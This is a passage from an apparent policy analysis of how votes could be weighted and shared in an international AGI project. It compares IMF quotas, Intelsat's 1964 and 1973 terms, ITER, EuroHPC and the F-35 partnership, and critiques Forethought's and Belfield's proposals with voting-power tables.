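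IMF members often agree far more than they would if each voted at random. In December 2023, members with 92.86% of the votes approved an increase in quotas, according to the IMF (2023). Governments might agree much less about whether to release a dangerous AI model than about the size of the IMF's reserves.

It would be hard to persuade a lead state to take Leech's advice. If all decisions needed only a simple majority, the state would gain voting power, but it could no longer be certain of blocking the few decisions it cares about most. American governments have consistently preferred to keep their veto.

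### Reforms that waited for Congress

In December 2010 the IMF's governors, who are mostly finance ministers and central bank heads, approved a reform that would double quotas and give more votes to large emerging economies such as China. The Obama administration had negotiated and supported the reform, but Congress had to approve the American part and didn't do so until December 2015. Some members of Congress worried about the risk to public money, and others wanted emerging economies to have less influence or the Fund to change how it lent.

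The other members couldn't go ahead without the United States, because the reform included a treaty amendment that needed 85% of the votes. The IMF's *Acceptances of the Proposed Amendment of the Articles of Agreement* (2017) records that members with 94.04% of the votes had accepted it by 21 January 2016. Without the American share, the total would have been only about 77%. The amendment took effect on 26 January, more than five years after the governors had approved it.

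The American government voted for the reform and it passed, but Congress kept it from taking effect. The United States kept its veto throughout, since the reform barely changed the American share. The delay angered the countries that were waiting for more votes, and this was probably one reason why China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which opened in January 2016. China has about a quarter of the votes there, and the most important decisions need 75%, so China can veto them, as the United States can in the IMF.

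The latest quota increase has followed much the same course. In December 2023 the governors agreed to raise every quota by 50%. The increase needs the consent of members with 85% of all quotas, and by 29 October 2025 members with 72.78% had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*. The United States has about 17.4% of quotas, so even if every other member had consented, the total would have reached only about 82.6%. The Board has repeatedly extended the deadline, most recently in May 2026, by six months to 15 November (IMF, *Extension of the Period for Consent to Increase Quotas*, 2026).

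The Trump administration supports the increase and asked Congress in its 2026 budget to authorise the American share. The US Treasury's *Treasury International Programs FY 2027 BIB* repeats the request, and Bessent was still trying to secure approval in mid-October 2026. The Treasury describes the payment as an exchange of monetary assets with no budget cost, and the increase doesn't change voting shares, so the United States would keep its veto. If Congress can take nearly three years over a payment like that, an AI project can't count on it to approve hundreds of billions of dollars for chips that will be out of date in a few years.

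Members have found it even harder to agree on a new division of votes. In 2010 they promised to review the quota formula by January 2013, but they still use the 2008 formula. The Atlantic Council's *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions* (2024) describes the next review, due in 2028, as the first chance since 2010 to change vote shares significantly. It also notes that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role.

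In April 2026, the ministers who guide the Fund endorsed principles for the review (IMF, 2026). Under these principles, quota shares should better reflect members' positions in the world economy, and changes should be gradual and protect the poorest members. Bessent also wants a new formula. At the ministers' October meeting in Bangkok, the governor of China's central bank, Pan Gongsheng, called for early agreement on a new formula and a clear timetable, according to TMTPost's *中国人民银行行长潘功胜出席第54届国际货币与金融委员会会议*. The United States and China therefore agree that the formula should change, but any shift in shares reduces some members' voting power and needs 85% of the votes to pass.

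### Who gets the money

Weighted votes might also affect who benefits from an organisation. For *The Global Democratic Deficit*, a study for the World Inequality Lab in Paris, Druschke and Nievas (2026) collected data on contributions, votes and spending for more than 60 international organisations between 1920 and 2024. They compared bodies where members that contribute more money get more votes, such as the IMF and the World Bank, with the United Nations, where they mostly don't.

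Every IMF vote costs the same, so votes take up a smaller share of a rich country's income. To gain 1% of the votes, countries in the poorest fifth would have to pay a share of their GDP about 26 times as large as those in the richest fifth would. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies including the United States, holds about 41% of the votes, which is short of a majority but more than enough to block any decision that needs 70% or 85%.

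Druschke and Nievas then looked at which developing countries received money. They counted each country's recent cooperation agreements with G7 members and classed the top quarter as aligned with the G7. About 70% of the IBRD's lending went to aligned countries with 52% of the developing world's population, and about 67% of the IMF's went to aligned countries with only 6%. At the UN, about 20% of funds went to countries aligned with the permanent members of the Security Council.

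Druschke and Nievas used a statistical model suited to data in which many countries receive nothing in a given year. They also followed the same countries over time and looked at what happened after elections brought in a new government. The link between alignment and money held under several definitions of alignment, including defence alliances and trade agreements. The researchers describe it as a systematic pattern rather than strict proof of cause and effect.

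The IMF figure is probably less striking than it looks. The Fund lends to countries in financial trouble, and a few very large loans can dominate its total, so a country's population is a poor guide to what it would receive from a neutral lender. The comparison with the UN also combines two differences, since the Security Council's permanent members include China and Russia, and the UN mostly doesn't make loans. The study gives good reason to suspect that large shareholders favour their friends, but it is weaker evidence that weighted votes are the cause, since powerful states can influence a lender in other ways.

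An AI project would hand out access to models and computing power instead of loans. Partners that aren't close allies of the lead state might reasonably fear that the project would favor those that are, especially in a shortage. They could ask for fixed shares of computing power in the founding treaty, so that a later vote couldn't take them away.

### Which contributions to an AI project would earn votes

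Money is the easiest contribution to count, but the members of an AI project would also supply chips, electricity, land and staff. The project would have to put a price on each of these before giving members votes for them. Valuing engineers at their government salaries might greatly understate their contribution, since AI companies have offered some researchers tens of millions of dollars. A country with cheap electricity would want credit for the money the project saves by using it, as well as for the amount billed.

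Some of the most valuable contributions have no obvious price. The Netherlands could help a project by letting ASML sell its machines to the project's chip supplier. The supplier would pay for the machines, so the Dutch would get no credit if the project counted only money spent. If the project instead credited them with the cost of doing without ASML, their contribution could be enormous, and every other supplier with few competitors would ask for the same treatment.

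Small changes in the value of contributions could decide who controls the project. Suppose the lead state's 52% in the nine-state example consists of 30 units of money and 22 units of chips, while the eight partners pay 6 units of money each. If an auditor values the chips a fifth lower, at 17.6 units, the lead state's contribution falls to 47.6 of 95.6 units, or 49.8%, and the partners can outvote it if they all vote together. Chips also lose value quickly as better ones appear, so the members would have to decide whether votes depend on the original price or the current one.

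The members therefore need to agree on who sets these values. If the lead state does, it can adjust its own voting share. If the members decide by vote, each valuation becomes a dispute over future votes, and the winning side can use its extra votes in the next valuation. An outside auditor would be more neutral, but the founders would still have to tell the auditor what to count. Mikesell's experience suggests that the founders would first settle the shares they wanted and then look for a method that produced them. For a small group of allies, it may be more honest to write the initial shares into the treaty and argue only about how they change later.

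Voting shares will change a lot if costs rise as fast as Belfield expects. Suppose the first generation costs 10 units and the lead state pays 52% of it, then the second costs 100 and it pays 40%. If votes follow total contributions, its share drops from 52% to 41%, because the second generation costs ten times as much as the first. A member of the World Bank normally has the right to buy enough new shares in a capital increase to keep its percentage, and an AI project could offer the same right. The lead state would still need its legislature to provide the money in time.

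The project could also recalculate votes automatically after each round of funding, much as the satellite organisation Intelsat adjusted votes to match members' use of its system. This would avoid long disputes like the IMF's over quotas, but the lead state could lose its majority without agreeing to the change. If a change in shares instead needs 85% of the votes, the lead state can block it, and so can any three partners with 6% each if they vote together.

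Partners may accept unequal votes more readily than developing countries' complaints suggest. Forethought thinks weighted voting would be feasible among Western allies, and notes that the United Kingdom and the Netherlands joined the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank with about 3% and 1% of the votes. But it acknowledges that governments may accept such rules only in lending institutions, where a small shareholder risks some money but not its security.

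### Weighted votes in the nine-state example

The table shows how the lead state would fare if votes were exactly proportional to contributions, again assuming each state votes by coin toss. In the last two rows, the lead state's share falls to 40% and each partner's rises to 7.5%.

| Lead state's share | Votes needed | Proposal passes | Lead outvoted, if it votes no | Lead blocked, if it votes yes | Lead's voting power | Each partner's voting power |
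|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | Simple majority | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 52% | Two thirds | 43% | 0% | 14% | 86% | 8% |
| 52% | 75% | 32% | 0% | 36% | 64% | 14% |
| 52% | 85% | 7% | 0% | 86% | 14% | 8% |
| 40% | Simple majority | 50% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 93% | 5% |
| 40% | Two thirds | 32% | 0% | 36% | 64% | 14% |

With 52% of the votes, the lead state can pass a decision alone under a simple majority, but it needs three of its eight partners under a two-thirds rule and six under an 85% rule. The partners can't outvote it, because together they hold 48%.

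Raising the threshold gives the partners more voting power only up to a point. Each partner's vote is decisive 8% of the time at two thirds and 14% at 75%, but only 8% at 85%, because few proposals then come within one vote of passing. At 75%, the lead state needs four partners to pass a proposal. This is the same rule as equal votes with a majority of five and a veto for the lead state, so governments that dislike the word "veto" could get the same result with weighted votes. A negotiator might find it useful to have both versions, since one gives every state an equal vote and the other rewards those who pay.

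If its partners are friendly, the lead state is quite safe with the middle thresholds. When each partner sides with it four times out of five, its proposals fail about 0.1% of the time at a two-thirds threshold, but 20% of the time at 85%. The lead state would therefore be unwise to apply 85%, the IMF's highest threshold, to each training run, though it might want that threshold for admitting members or releasing model weights.

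When its share falls to 40%, the lead state loses formal control but is still very hard to outvote. At least seven of the eight partners have to vote together to defeat it by simple majority, which happens in 3.5% of cases. It needs only two partners to pass a proposal, so it is also blocked in 3.5% of cases. It keeps 93% of the voting power it had when it controlled the project outright.

That figure depends on the partners voting separately. If all eight agree on a common position before each meeting, they cast their 60% of the votes together and the lead state has no voting power. Constituencies would also reduce the lead state's power, but by less. Suppose the lead state again holds 52% of the votes, decisions need a two-thirds majority, and the partners form two groups of four, each with one director who casts 24%. The lead state is then blocked whenever both directors oppose it, which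 happens 25% of the time instead of 14%.

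## Weighted voting in joint technology projects: Intelsat and the AGI plan based on it

Intelsat used weighted voting to build shared technology, rather than to lend money as the IMF and the World Bank do. In August 1964 the United States, a group of European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia agreed to jointly own and run a global system of communications satellites. The United States had a large technological lead and most of the votes, much as it would in a joint AI project. Forethought modelled its plan for a joint AGI project on Intelsat.

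The US government could have built the satellites alone. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the government chose a joint project because it wanted a quick success in the space race, influence in developing countries, and a way to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a private network that would mostly serve rich countries. Gleason, an official at the US telecommunications agency, later testified that Intelsat also spread the system's risks among telephone companies. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get.

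### Who held the votes in 1964

Members voted in a committee, where each member's number of votes equalled the percentage of the cost it had agreed to pay. Negotiators based these percentages on estimates of each country's international telephone traffic. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share by including calls to places such as Hawaii and Guam. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists the starting shares of 19 members.

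| Member | Share of cost and votes |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
| United Kingdom | 8.4% |
| France | 6.1% |
| West Germany | 6.1% |
| Twelve other European members | 9.9% |
| Canada | 3.75% |
| Australia | 2.75% |
| Japan | 2.0% |

When a new member joined, the existing members' shares shrank in proportion, but newcomers could take no more than 17% of the votes in total. The American share started at 61%, so it couldn't fall below 61% × 0.83, or about 50.6%. Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1% and a minimum of 50.5%, but from a start of 60.1% the American share could have fallen to 49.9%.

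The committee had to try for unanimity first. If that failed, most decisions needed only a majority of the votes cast, so the United States, with 61 votes, could make them alone. The agreement listed fourteen subjects that needed wider support, including the type of satellite system, budgets, large contracts, launches and the charges to users. On these, the yes votes had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, so a proposal needed 73.5 votes. The other members had 39 votes between them and could pass nothing without the United States.

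Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962, cast the American votes. It also managed the satellite system under the supervision of the committee, where it held a majority of the votes. But its partners had some say over its fee, which was one of the fourteen subjects.

Partners also had protection against rising costs. The members expected to spend $200 million, and none had to contribute to spending above that total. If a member declined, the others could pay its share and take over the corresponding votes. All the members had to hold a special conference before total contributions could exceed $300 million. An AI project whose costs rose tenfold with each generation would need a similar rule, though partners that declined to contribute would soon have very few votes.

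### A European block that lasted sixty days

The European members together had 30.5 votes. If they all opposed a budget, the United States could add only the 8.5 votes of Canada, Australia and Japan to its own, four short of the 12.5 more it needed. Europe had to stay together to block the budget, because Italy and Switzerland, with 4.2 votes between them, could have given the United States enough votes to pass it.

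The agreement also limited how long Europe could block some decisions on its own. If the committee had not decided after 60 days, the extra votes needed fell from 12.5 to 8.5 for the choice of satellite system, budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5, so Europe could then block these decisions only if at least one of the three joined it. Forethought notes that the United States had insisted on including the three countries in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe.

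The lower figure applied more narrowly than Forethought's summary suggests. It covered only the first experimental satellites and the system for basic global coverage, which members hoped to complete in 1967. Later improvements still needed the full 12.5 votes. Europe's influence over those improvements also weakened as Intelsat grew, because the 12.5 stayed fixed while each founder's share shrank. Once newcomers held about 4.4% of the votes, they could supply all 12.5 together with Canada, Australia and Japan, and the United States would no longer need any European votes.

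An AI project could adopt the same rule. In the nine-state example, the lead state has 52% of the votes and each partner has 6%. The lead state would need three partners to add 12.5 points under the first requirement, and two to add 8.5 under the second. If the partners voted by coin toss, they would block the lead state 14% of the time under the first requirement and 3.5% under the second. A partner worried about a training run would have two months to win others over or negotiate changes. A lead state in a hurry would know that a deadlock would probably end soon, but it would also have a reason to wait out the 60 days instead of making concessions.

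### The terms of 1973

The 1964 terms were temporary, and members had promised to negotiate permanent ones, which they hoped to bring into force by 1970. The temporary terms applied until the permanent ones took effect, so delay favoured the United States. Talks opened in February 1969, and the permanent terms took effect four years later.

Abbott Washburn, one of the American negotiators, recalled in an interview published by COMSAT History that the central issue was how to internationalise Intelsat, which for six years had been "very much a creature of the United States". He credited Japan and Australia with the breakthrough, a package of compromises they put together in 1970.

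DIPublico's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), the text that the members eventually signed, gave control of the satellites to a Board of about 20 governors, plus up to five who represented groups of small members by region. Votes depended on each member's use of the system, but no governor could cast more than 40% of them. The other governors divided any excess equally. If American use had earned 50% of the votes on a Board of 20, each of the other 19 governors would have gained about half a percentage point. That would have made little difference to the United Kingdom, but it would have increased the votes of a governor with 1% by about half.

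A substantive decision could pass with the support of either at least four governors who together held two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40% of the votes, the United States could always block a decision under the first rule. But on a Board of 20, any 17 governors could outvote it under the second. The United States, which had previously been able to settle most questions alone, now needed three other governors on its side to be sure of stopping a proposal.

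Two larger bodies, one for governments and one for the telephone companies and agencies that invested, gave each member one vote and required a two-thirds majority for substantive decisions. (Forethought's table describes voting in the investors' meeting as weighted, but the treaty gives each investor one vote.) Both bodies dealt with general policy, amendments and broad rules on charges, and couldn't interfere with the Board's powers. A new Director General, whom the Board chose and the governments confirmed, replaced Comsat as manager after a transition that lasted until 1979.

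### What Intelsat achieved

Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965, eight months after the founding agreement. Its satellites covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing, and it kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. The Soviet Union started a rival system, but it stayed small. Competition from regional satellites and fibre-optic cables later weakened Intelsat's position, and its members privatised it in 2001.

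The voting rule only partly explains Intelsat's early speed. Comsat had ordered the first satellite before anyone signed the agreement, and the United States had the rockets to launch it. Intelsat is good evidence that partners will join and pay for a project under a rule that gives the lead state a majority, and that such a project can build difficult technology quickly. It is weaker evidence about what happens when the partners seriously object.

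Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously under the 1964 terms, but gives no count of contested votes. Frequent unanimity fits equally well with a group that mostly agreed and with European members who knew the United States could probably get its way after two months and settled for what they could get before then. The IMF's habit of consensus is ambiguous in the same way.

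Partners had less success in winning contracts. Under the 1964 agreement, the committee was to spread work among the members roughly in proportion to their shares, but only when bids were comparable in quality, price and timing. According to Levy's *INTELSAT* (1975), firms outside the United States received 28% of the $106 million spent on the Intelsat IV satellites. Their countries had begun with 39% of the votes. The most capable contractors for an AI project would also be mostly American, so partners might win little work if the project favoured them only when bids were comparable.

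### ITER and EuroHPC

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, gives its largest contributor much less control. Its members are the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea. According to *lit review of some international organisations*, an informal research note, they vote in proportion to their contributions, which gives the EU about 45% of the votes and each of the others about 10%. But they must agree unanimously on the budget, changes to cost shares, new members, amendments and the choice of Director-General, so a member that pays a tenth of the cost can block one that pays nearly half. ITER is many years behind schedule, although engineering problems account for much of the delay. A government that believes it is in an AI race would find such a delay harder to accept than fusion researchers do.

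EuroHPC, through which the EU and European governments jointly buy supercomputers and now also fund computing centres for AI, divides votes differently. The European Commission, representing the EU, holds half of the votes on the governing board, and the participating states share the rest. The Commission can therefore block any decision but can't pass one alone. The United States might find that hard to accept if it started with 52%, even though giving up slightly more than two points would be enough to make every decision depend on support from at least one partner. The Commission also acts for a union to which most of the other members belong, so it isn't a rival power in the way the United States could be.

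### The voting rules in Forethought's plan

Forethought published its plan in January 2026. The nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan makes the most advanced chips but would not be a founder, because Forethought wants to leave open the possibility of China joining. Votes would be allocated according to how much of the project each member owns.

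| Owner | Share of the project | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| Eight other founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Only if the buyer is a country |

A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, which means six of the nine. Major decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to put on its behaviour, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights. Forethought thinks limiting the partners' influence to a few subjects makes the plan more feasible and less likely to get stuck in bureaucracy.

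Any four founders could block a major decision by refusing to agree. For example, the four chip-supplying partners could do so, as could the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. New Zealand's refusal would count as much as Japan's, however little of the project New Zealand owned. The United States could block any major decision by itself, since the other owners have at most 48% of the votes.

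The vote threshold gives countries that join later some influence. If countries buy the whole 23% and every share carries a vote, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67%, a third of a point more than they need. Later members can't block the founders when all nine agree. But if one founder with 1% or more objects, the United States needs votes from outside the founding group.

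Intelsat's partners had a say over more of the daily business than partners would have under Forethought's plan. The fourteen subjects they voted on included budgets, large contracts and launches, while Forethought's list of major decisions includes neither the budget nor the start of a training run. The list may be incomplete, and a supermajority would have to approve a safety policy that the project must follow. But unless that policy covers the size and timing of training runs, the United States could double the budget and start the next run without any partner's vote. By the time a finished model came up for deployment, several of the decisions partners would care about most would then already have been made.

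Enforcing the project's agreements also counts as a major decision. If the United States broke them, it could use its 52% to block any collective penalty, a kind of veto that Baruch wanted no country to have in 1946. The AGI plan instead relies on kill switches and divided keys to the model weights for protection.

### Shares that cannot vote

Companies and individuals could buy part of the 23% on sale, but only countries could vote. This leaves a gap in the rules that could give the United States more than two thirds of the votes. If companies bought all 23%, only 77 of every 100 shares would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52 of those, or 67.5%.

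That outcome requires companies to buy at least 22 of the 23 points, which the plan would sell in stages. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would also have 52 of 77 votes on the first day, when the project would choose its AI company and write the first limits on the model's behaviour.

The 10% reserved for countries in good standing widens the gap. These are countries that stop training frontier models and don't attack members, whether or not they join. The plan bases votes on ownership, but the draft treaty in its appendix lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. If non-members' shares carry no votes, companies would need to buy only 12 of the 23 points to give the United States two thirds of the votes. If companies bought all 23, the United States would have 52 of 67 votes, or 77.6%.

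Under the main plan, the United States couldn't make a major decision alone, because five other founders would have to agree. The draft treaty omits that condition and requires only two thirds of the votes. Under that wording, the United States could release the model weights, exclude a willing member or amend the treaty without any other member's support. The omission removes the partners' main protection, but it may well be an oversight, since Forethought describes the plan as work in progress.

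The draft treaty could close the gap by including the condition about founders and counting the two thirds against all shares, not only those that carry votes. The United States would then always need another 14.7 points of support. However, every share without a vote would in effect count as a no, so if companies held the whole 23%, the United States would need nearly three fifths of the 25 points left to other countries.

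### The double threshold in the nine-state example

In the nine-state example, the lead state needs three partners to reach two thirds of the votes, but five to reach two thirds of the founders. The founder requirement is stricter, so it decides the result whenever the lead state votes yes. These figures again assume that each state votes by coin toss.

| Requirement | Proposal passes | Lead outvoted, if it votes no | Lead blocked, if it votes yes | Lead's voting power | Each partner's voting power |
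|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of votes | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Two thirds of votes | 43% | 0% | 14% | 86% | 8% |
| Two thirds of founders | 25% | 14% | 64% | 22% | 22% |
| Two thirds of both | 18% | 0% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Under the double threshold, the partners can never outvote the lead state, but they block it in 163 of the 256 ways they can vote, or 64%. The risk of being blocked is the same with equal votes and a threshold of six, and it again falls to 6% if each partner sides with the lead state four times out of five. The United States could probably accept such a rule for a few decisions among close allies, but would find it hard to accept for every budget.

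The founders could make the second threshold less strict without reducing the partners' voting power. If a major decision needed the agreement of five founders instead of six, the partners would block the lead state 36% of the time instead of 64%, but each partner's voting power would still be 14%. The lower threshold would make it easier for a partner to help pass a decision and harder to help stop one, and the two effects cancel out. Partners that mainly fear a reckless deployment would still have good reason to ask for six, because four refusals would then be enough to prevent it.

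Under either version, partners could not withdraw a model already in use without the lead state's vote. They could keep some power over it by approving it only for a fixed period.

### How far AI resembles satellites

Forethought sees several differences between AGI and satellites. The economic gains from AGI could be much larger, so allies might accept terms that favour the United States, because even a small share would be worth a great deal. Governments have been less involved in developing AI than they were in developing satellites, so they might find a joint project harder to run. The United States also depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites. This could get the allies better terms than Europe got in 1964, but it could also slow the negotiations.

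The most serious difference between Intelsat and an AGI project for a voting rule is probably AI's military uses. Armed forces built their own satellite systems, so Intelsat's members voted mainly on a commercial service. A general AI system would be useful for intelligence, cyberattacks and weapons research as well as business, and these uses would be hard to separate. Forethought suggests limiting full access to a few trusted countries.

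*Thoughts on AGI and world government* describes a stake that no satellite vote had. The obvious way to run an AGI project is to let its board make the final decision wherever the AI's written principles are unclear or need changing. The board would then ultimately control how the AI behaves, and perhaps how later systems behave too. If AI improved quickly enough, the project could become more powerful than any country outside it. A European government that lost a vote in Intelsat had to accept a satellite it liked less, but losing a vote on whose instructions an AGI follows could affect a country's independence. Partners might therefore demand more than Intelsat gave them, and Washington might offer less.

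Forethought expects its plan to be "almost certainly off-base in the specifics" and doesn't currently intend to develop it further. It worries that an international project would be bureaucratic, and that any central project could concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. In a footnote, *An international project to develop AGI* says that its author has become more hesitant since first writing the plan, for two reasons. The author now thinks AI is less likely to improve explosively through better software alone, and companies may have ordinary commercial reasons to make their AI do what people want. Both reasons would weaken the case for the project under any voting rule.

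### Temporary terms and who benefits from delay

Intelsat's founders reached agreement two years after the American law that began the process, partly because they adopted temporary terms and left the hardest questions for later. The United States wanted control over early choices, above all the type of satellite, and cared less about later ones. The Europeans expected to catch up technologically and then bargain from a stronger position. Forethought's draft treaty copies this approach, requiring permanent terms within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first.

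The bargain might not work as well for AI. Europe could expect the American lead in satellites to shrink, but a country that controlled AGI might extend its lead. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would be less willing to trade away later influence if it expected to become more dominant. Partners worry that they will have nothing left to bargain with by the time they renegotiate, because the project might no longer need their chips or researchers five years after AGI.

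The draft also doesn't specify who appoints the expert committee that would decide, if necessary, when the project had reached AGI. If the appointment is an ordinary decision, the United States could choose the experts alone and so influence when the five years begin. The draft doesn't specify what happens if members miss the deadline, either. Under the Intelsat agreement, the old terms continued. The same rule here would leave the United States with its 52% for as long as it refused a new deal.

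Partners could instead ask for an earlier review, perhaps before each new generation of chips, when the project would still need their money and equipment. They could also ask for the American share to fall automatically if the deadline passed. The United States would have reason to refuse, but it accepted in 1964 that its control of Intelsat would be temporary, and it accepted the 40% limit in 1971.

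### Countries with little or no vote

The nine founders have less than a tenth of the world's people and would own 67% of the project. All other countries in good standing would share 10%, half divided equally among them and half by population. India, with more than a sixth of the world's people, would get about 1%. A very small country would get about 0.03%. Even if these shares carried votes, a seat on the governing board would require more than 1% of the investment, and shares received for free wouldn't count toward that.

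Other countries could buy into the project, but they would all be competing with companies for 23%. Many couldn't afford a meaningful share. They would still face pressure to accept the project's limits on training, because the project would bar holdouts from trade in AI. Countries that complied would receive a portion of the profits, access to some models and a promise that the project would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Without votes, they would have little way to enforce that promise.

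Forethought concedes that the plan underrepresents most of the world's population, but argues that no project can succeed without the United States and that the United States would not agree to less influence. If both claims are true, a fairer distribution of votes would result in no project. But the second claim is a guess about a negotiation that hasn't happened, and it could justify only the American share, not the way the remaining 48% is divided.

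Intelsat offers some support for starting with a small group of members. The United States kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the first negotiations, partly because it expected them to demand equal votes. Many developing countries joined later, and from 1973 each member government had an equal vote in Intelsat's assembly. But satellites that carried other countries' telephone calls posed no great threat to them while they waited for those votes.

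## Projects in which the lead state decides and its partners are consulted

Belfield doubts that the United States would share decisions by vote, even on terms as favourable to it as Intelsat's. He expects it to decide and then notify or consult its allies and the companies involved.

Partners would still have some influence, because they would agree terms before joining, raise concerns during the project, and leave if they were unhappy enough. Belfield calls the last two "voice" and "exit", terms from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 described complaining and leaving as the two ways people respond when they are dissatisfied with an organisation. Complaints usually have more effect when the person complaining could leave.

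### How much a threat to leave is worth

Belfield argues that the project would have to keep most participating states "more or less on board", because otherwise they could withdraw. One partner's withdrawal would have little effect, at least financially, so partners would need to threaten to leave together. In the nine-state example, a partner that leaves removes 6% of the budget, and the lead state can cover the gap by raising its contribution from 52 to 58 units. If all eight leave, its contribution rises to 100.

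A partner's threat to withdraw is strongest before it has paid. Under Belfield's plan, the members would decide every one to two years whether to fund the next cluster, and a dissatisfied partner could refuse. Leaving between these decisions would achieve less, since the chips would already be in an American data centre.

A country that supplies chips or the machines to make them could do more damage by withholding them than its share of the budget suggests. But chips already delivered would keep working, so an embargo would mostly affect the next generation. The supplier would also lose some of its best customers. ASML's most advanced machines contain American parts, including a light source from a company in San Diego, so Washington could retaliate through its own export rules. A threat to cut off supplies might be believable if partners thought a training run endangered their own countries,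 but it would be much less believable in a dispute over contracts.

A partner also needs an alternative to the project. In 2024 Belfield cited reports that the European Commission was considering spending €100 billion on AI research over five to seven years. He thought this funding could become the core of a project without the United States. European governments have since launched a laboratory with initial funding of about a hundredth of that amount.

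Belfield expects the allied project to be safer than a national one partly because it would include "several decision-makers", but under his preferred structure only one government decides. He answers that consultation itself restrains a government. Officials would have to gather evidence and share it with people who could disagree, and he argues that a president could hardly plan a surprise attack with advanced AI while persuading allies and companies to go along. This works only if the partners hear about a decision in time to object. A duty to give them a month's notice of each training run would be a small burden on the United States. Without it, partners could be "notified" of a run after it has begun.

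### What F-35 partners got for their money

Belfield's preferred comparison is the F-35 fighter, also called the Joint Strike Fighter, which the United States developed with eight partner countries and Lockheed Martin as the main contractor. He puts the initial research and development at $400 billion, similar to the cost of a very large AI cluster. GAO's *Joint Strike Fighter Acquisition* (2003), a review by the US Congress's auditor, gives about $33 billion for the development phase, so the precedent for sharing development costs is about a twelfth as large as he suggests.

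Partners joined at one of three levels, depending mainly on how much they paid.

| Level | Country | Share of development cost | Staff in the programme office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead | United States | 86.3% | Ran the office |
| I | United Kingdom | 6.2% | 10 |
| II | Italy | 3.1% | 5 |
| II | Netherlands | 2.4% | 3 |
| III | Turkey, Australia, Norway, Denmark, Canada | 0.3% to 0.5% each | 1 each |

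The United Kingdom helped to set the aircraft's requirements, weighed performance against cost with the Americans, and took part in choosing the contractor. The five partners at the lowest level had no direct vote on requirements. Partners at higher levels also had wider rights to use the project's data. The United Kingdom could use it for future work on any version of the F-35, while those at the lowest level could use it only for the project itself. All nine countries sat on an executive committee that reviewed progress and finances. Partners could take complaints to the US Department of Defense, which its officials described to GAO as a "court of appeals", although the department also ran the programme.

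The governments did create formal votes for the aircraft's operational tests, and gave them to two American commanders and one British officer. The Dutch and Australian delegates had no vote, although the Netherlands paid 7% of the shared costs and the United Kingdom paid 8%. If the committee couldn't reach a decision in time, testing continued under an American officer, so the default favoured the lead state. The tests began years late, according to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *The phases of the JSF programme*, and the Dutch had to pay to store their test aircraft while they waited.

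Partners had better protection against rising costs. The estimate for the development phase rose from $21.2 billion to $33.1 billion between 1996 and 2003, but the partners did not have to pay any of the increase because the Americans had ordered the changes. No one could raise a partner's contribution without its consent. The partners gave up control in return for a limit on what they could lose. An AI project could offer the same bargain for its first cluster, but a lead state that wanted help with costs growing tenfold each generation would soon need to ask its partners for more money.

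### Bargaining over the aircraft

The partners had more leverage over production, because the Americans wanted them to buy hundreds of aircraft. Maclean's *About that contract* explains that signing the production agreement in 2006 did not commit a country to buying any. The United Kingdom feared that Washington would withhold the stealth and electronics technology it needed to maintain and modify its own jets. Aviation International News' *JSF Partners Craft Technology MOU* (2006) describes new agreements intended to ease that fear. When the British minister Paul Drayson signed in Washington, he told reporters that it was "absolutely right for us to have a Plan B", according to DefenceTalk. The British could plausibly have bought a European fighter instead, but a partner in an AI project might find no comparable model for sale outside the United States and China.

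Since then, the partners have had a say through a steering board. The JSF Executive Steering Board's *Decision Memorandum # 5* (2008) changed the number of aircraft each country planned to buy, and was issued in the names of all nine governments. But the F-35 Joint Program Office, which carries out the production agreement, represents the US government. The United States could also raise the price for its partners by buying fewer aircraft, since it was due to buy more than three quarters of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that at one steering meeting Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, said that because of budget cuts the United States "can't make a firm commitment" on its own purchases.

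A government that has built up an industry around a joint project will also think hard before it uses its right to leave, because leaving could put future industrial benefits at risk. In March 2025 Canada's prime minister ordered a review of the country's planned purchase of the aircraft, according to the Government of Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025). Canadian companies had already won work on the aircraft, and the auditor general told parliament that future industrial benefits depended on buying it as a partner, according to a record on openparliament.ca.

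### Turkey's removal

Turkey put $175 million into developing the F-35 and expected to buy 100. It also bought the S-400, a Russian air defence system, and the United States feared that Russia could use it to gather information about the fighter. The United States and other NATO governments warned Turkey several times, according to a letter from the Office of Congressman Lawler. The United States removed Turkey from the programme in July 2019, and Congress then restricted transfers of the aircraft by law.

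The F-35 production agreement was supposed to last until 2052, but it gave Turkey little protection. The other members cancelled it and signed a new one without Turkey, a Pentagon official told Anadolu Agency, the Turkish state news agency, in a report carried by Bianet in April 2021. Turkish companies were still making parts for the aircraft at that point, because the United States could stop delivering finished jets at once but needed longer to replace suppliers. Being a supplier therefore reduced the immediate harm to Turkish firms but didn't keep their government in the programme.

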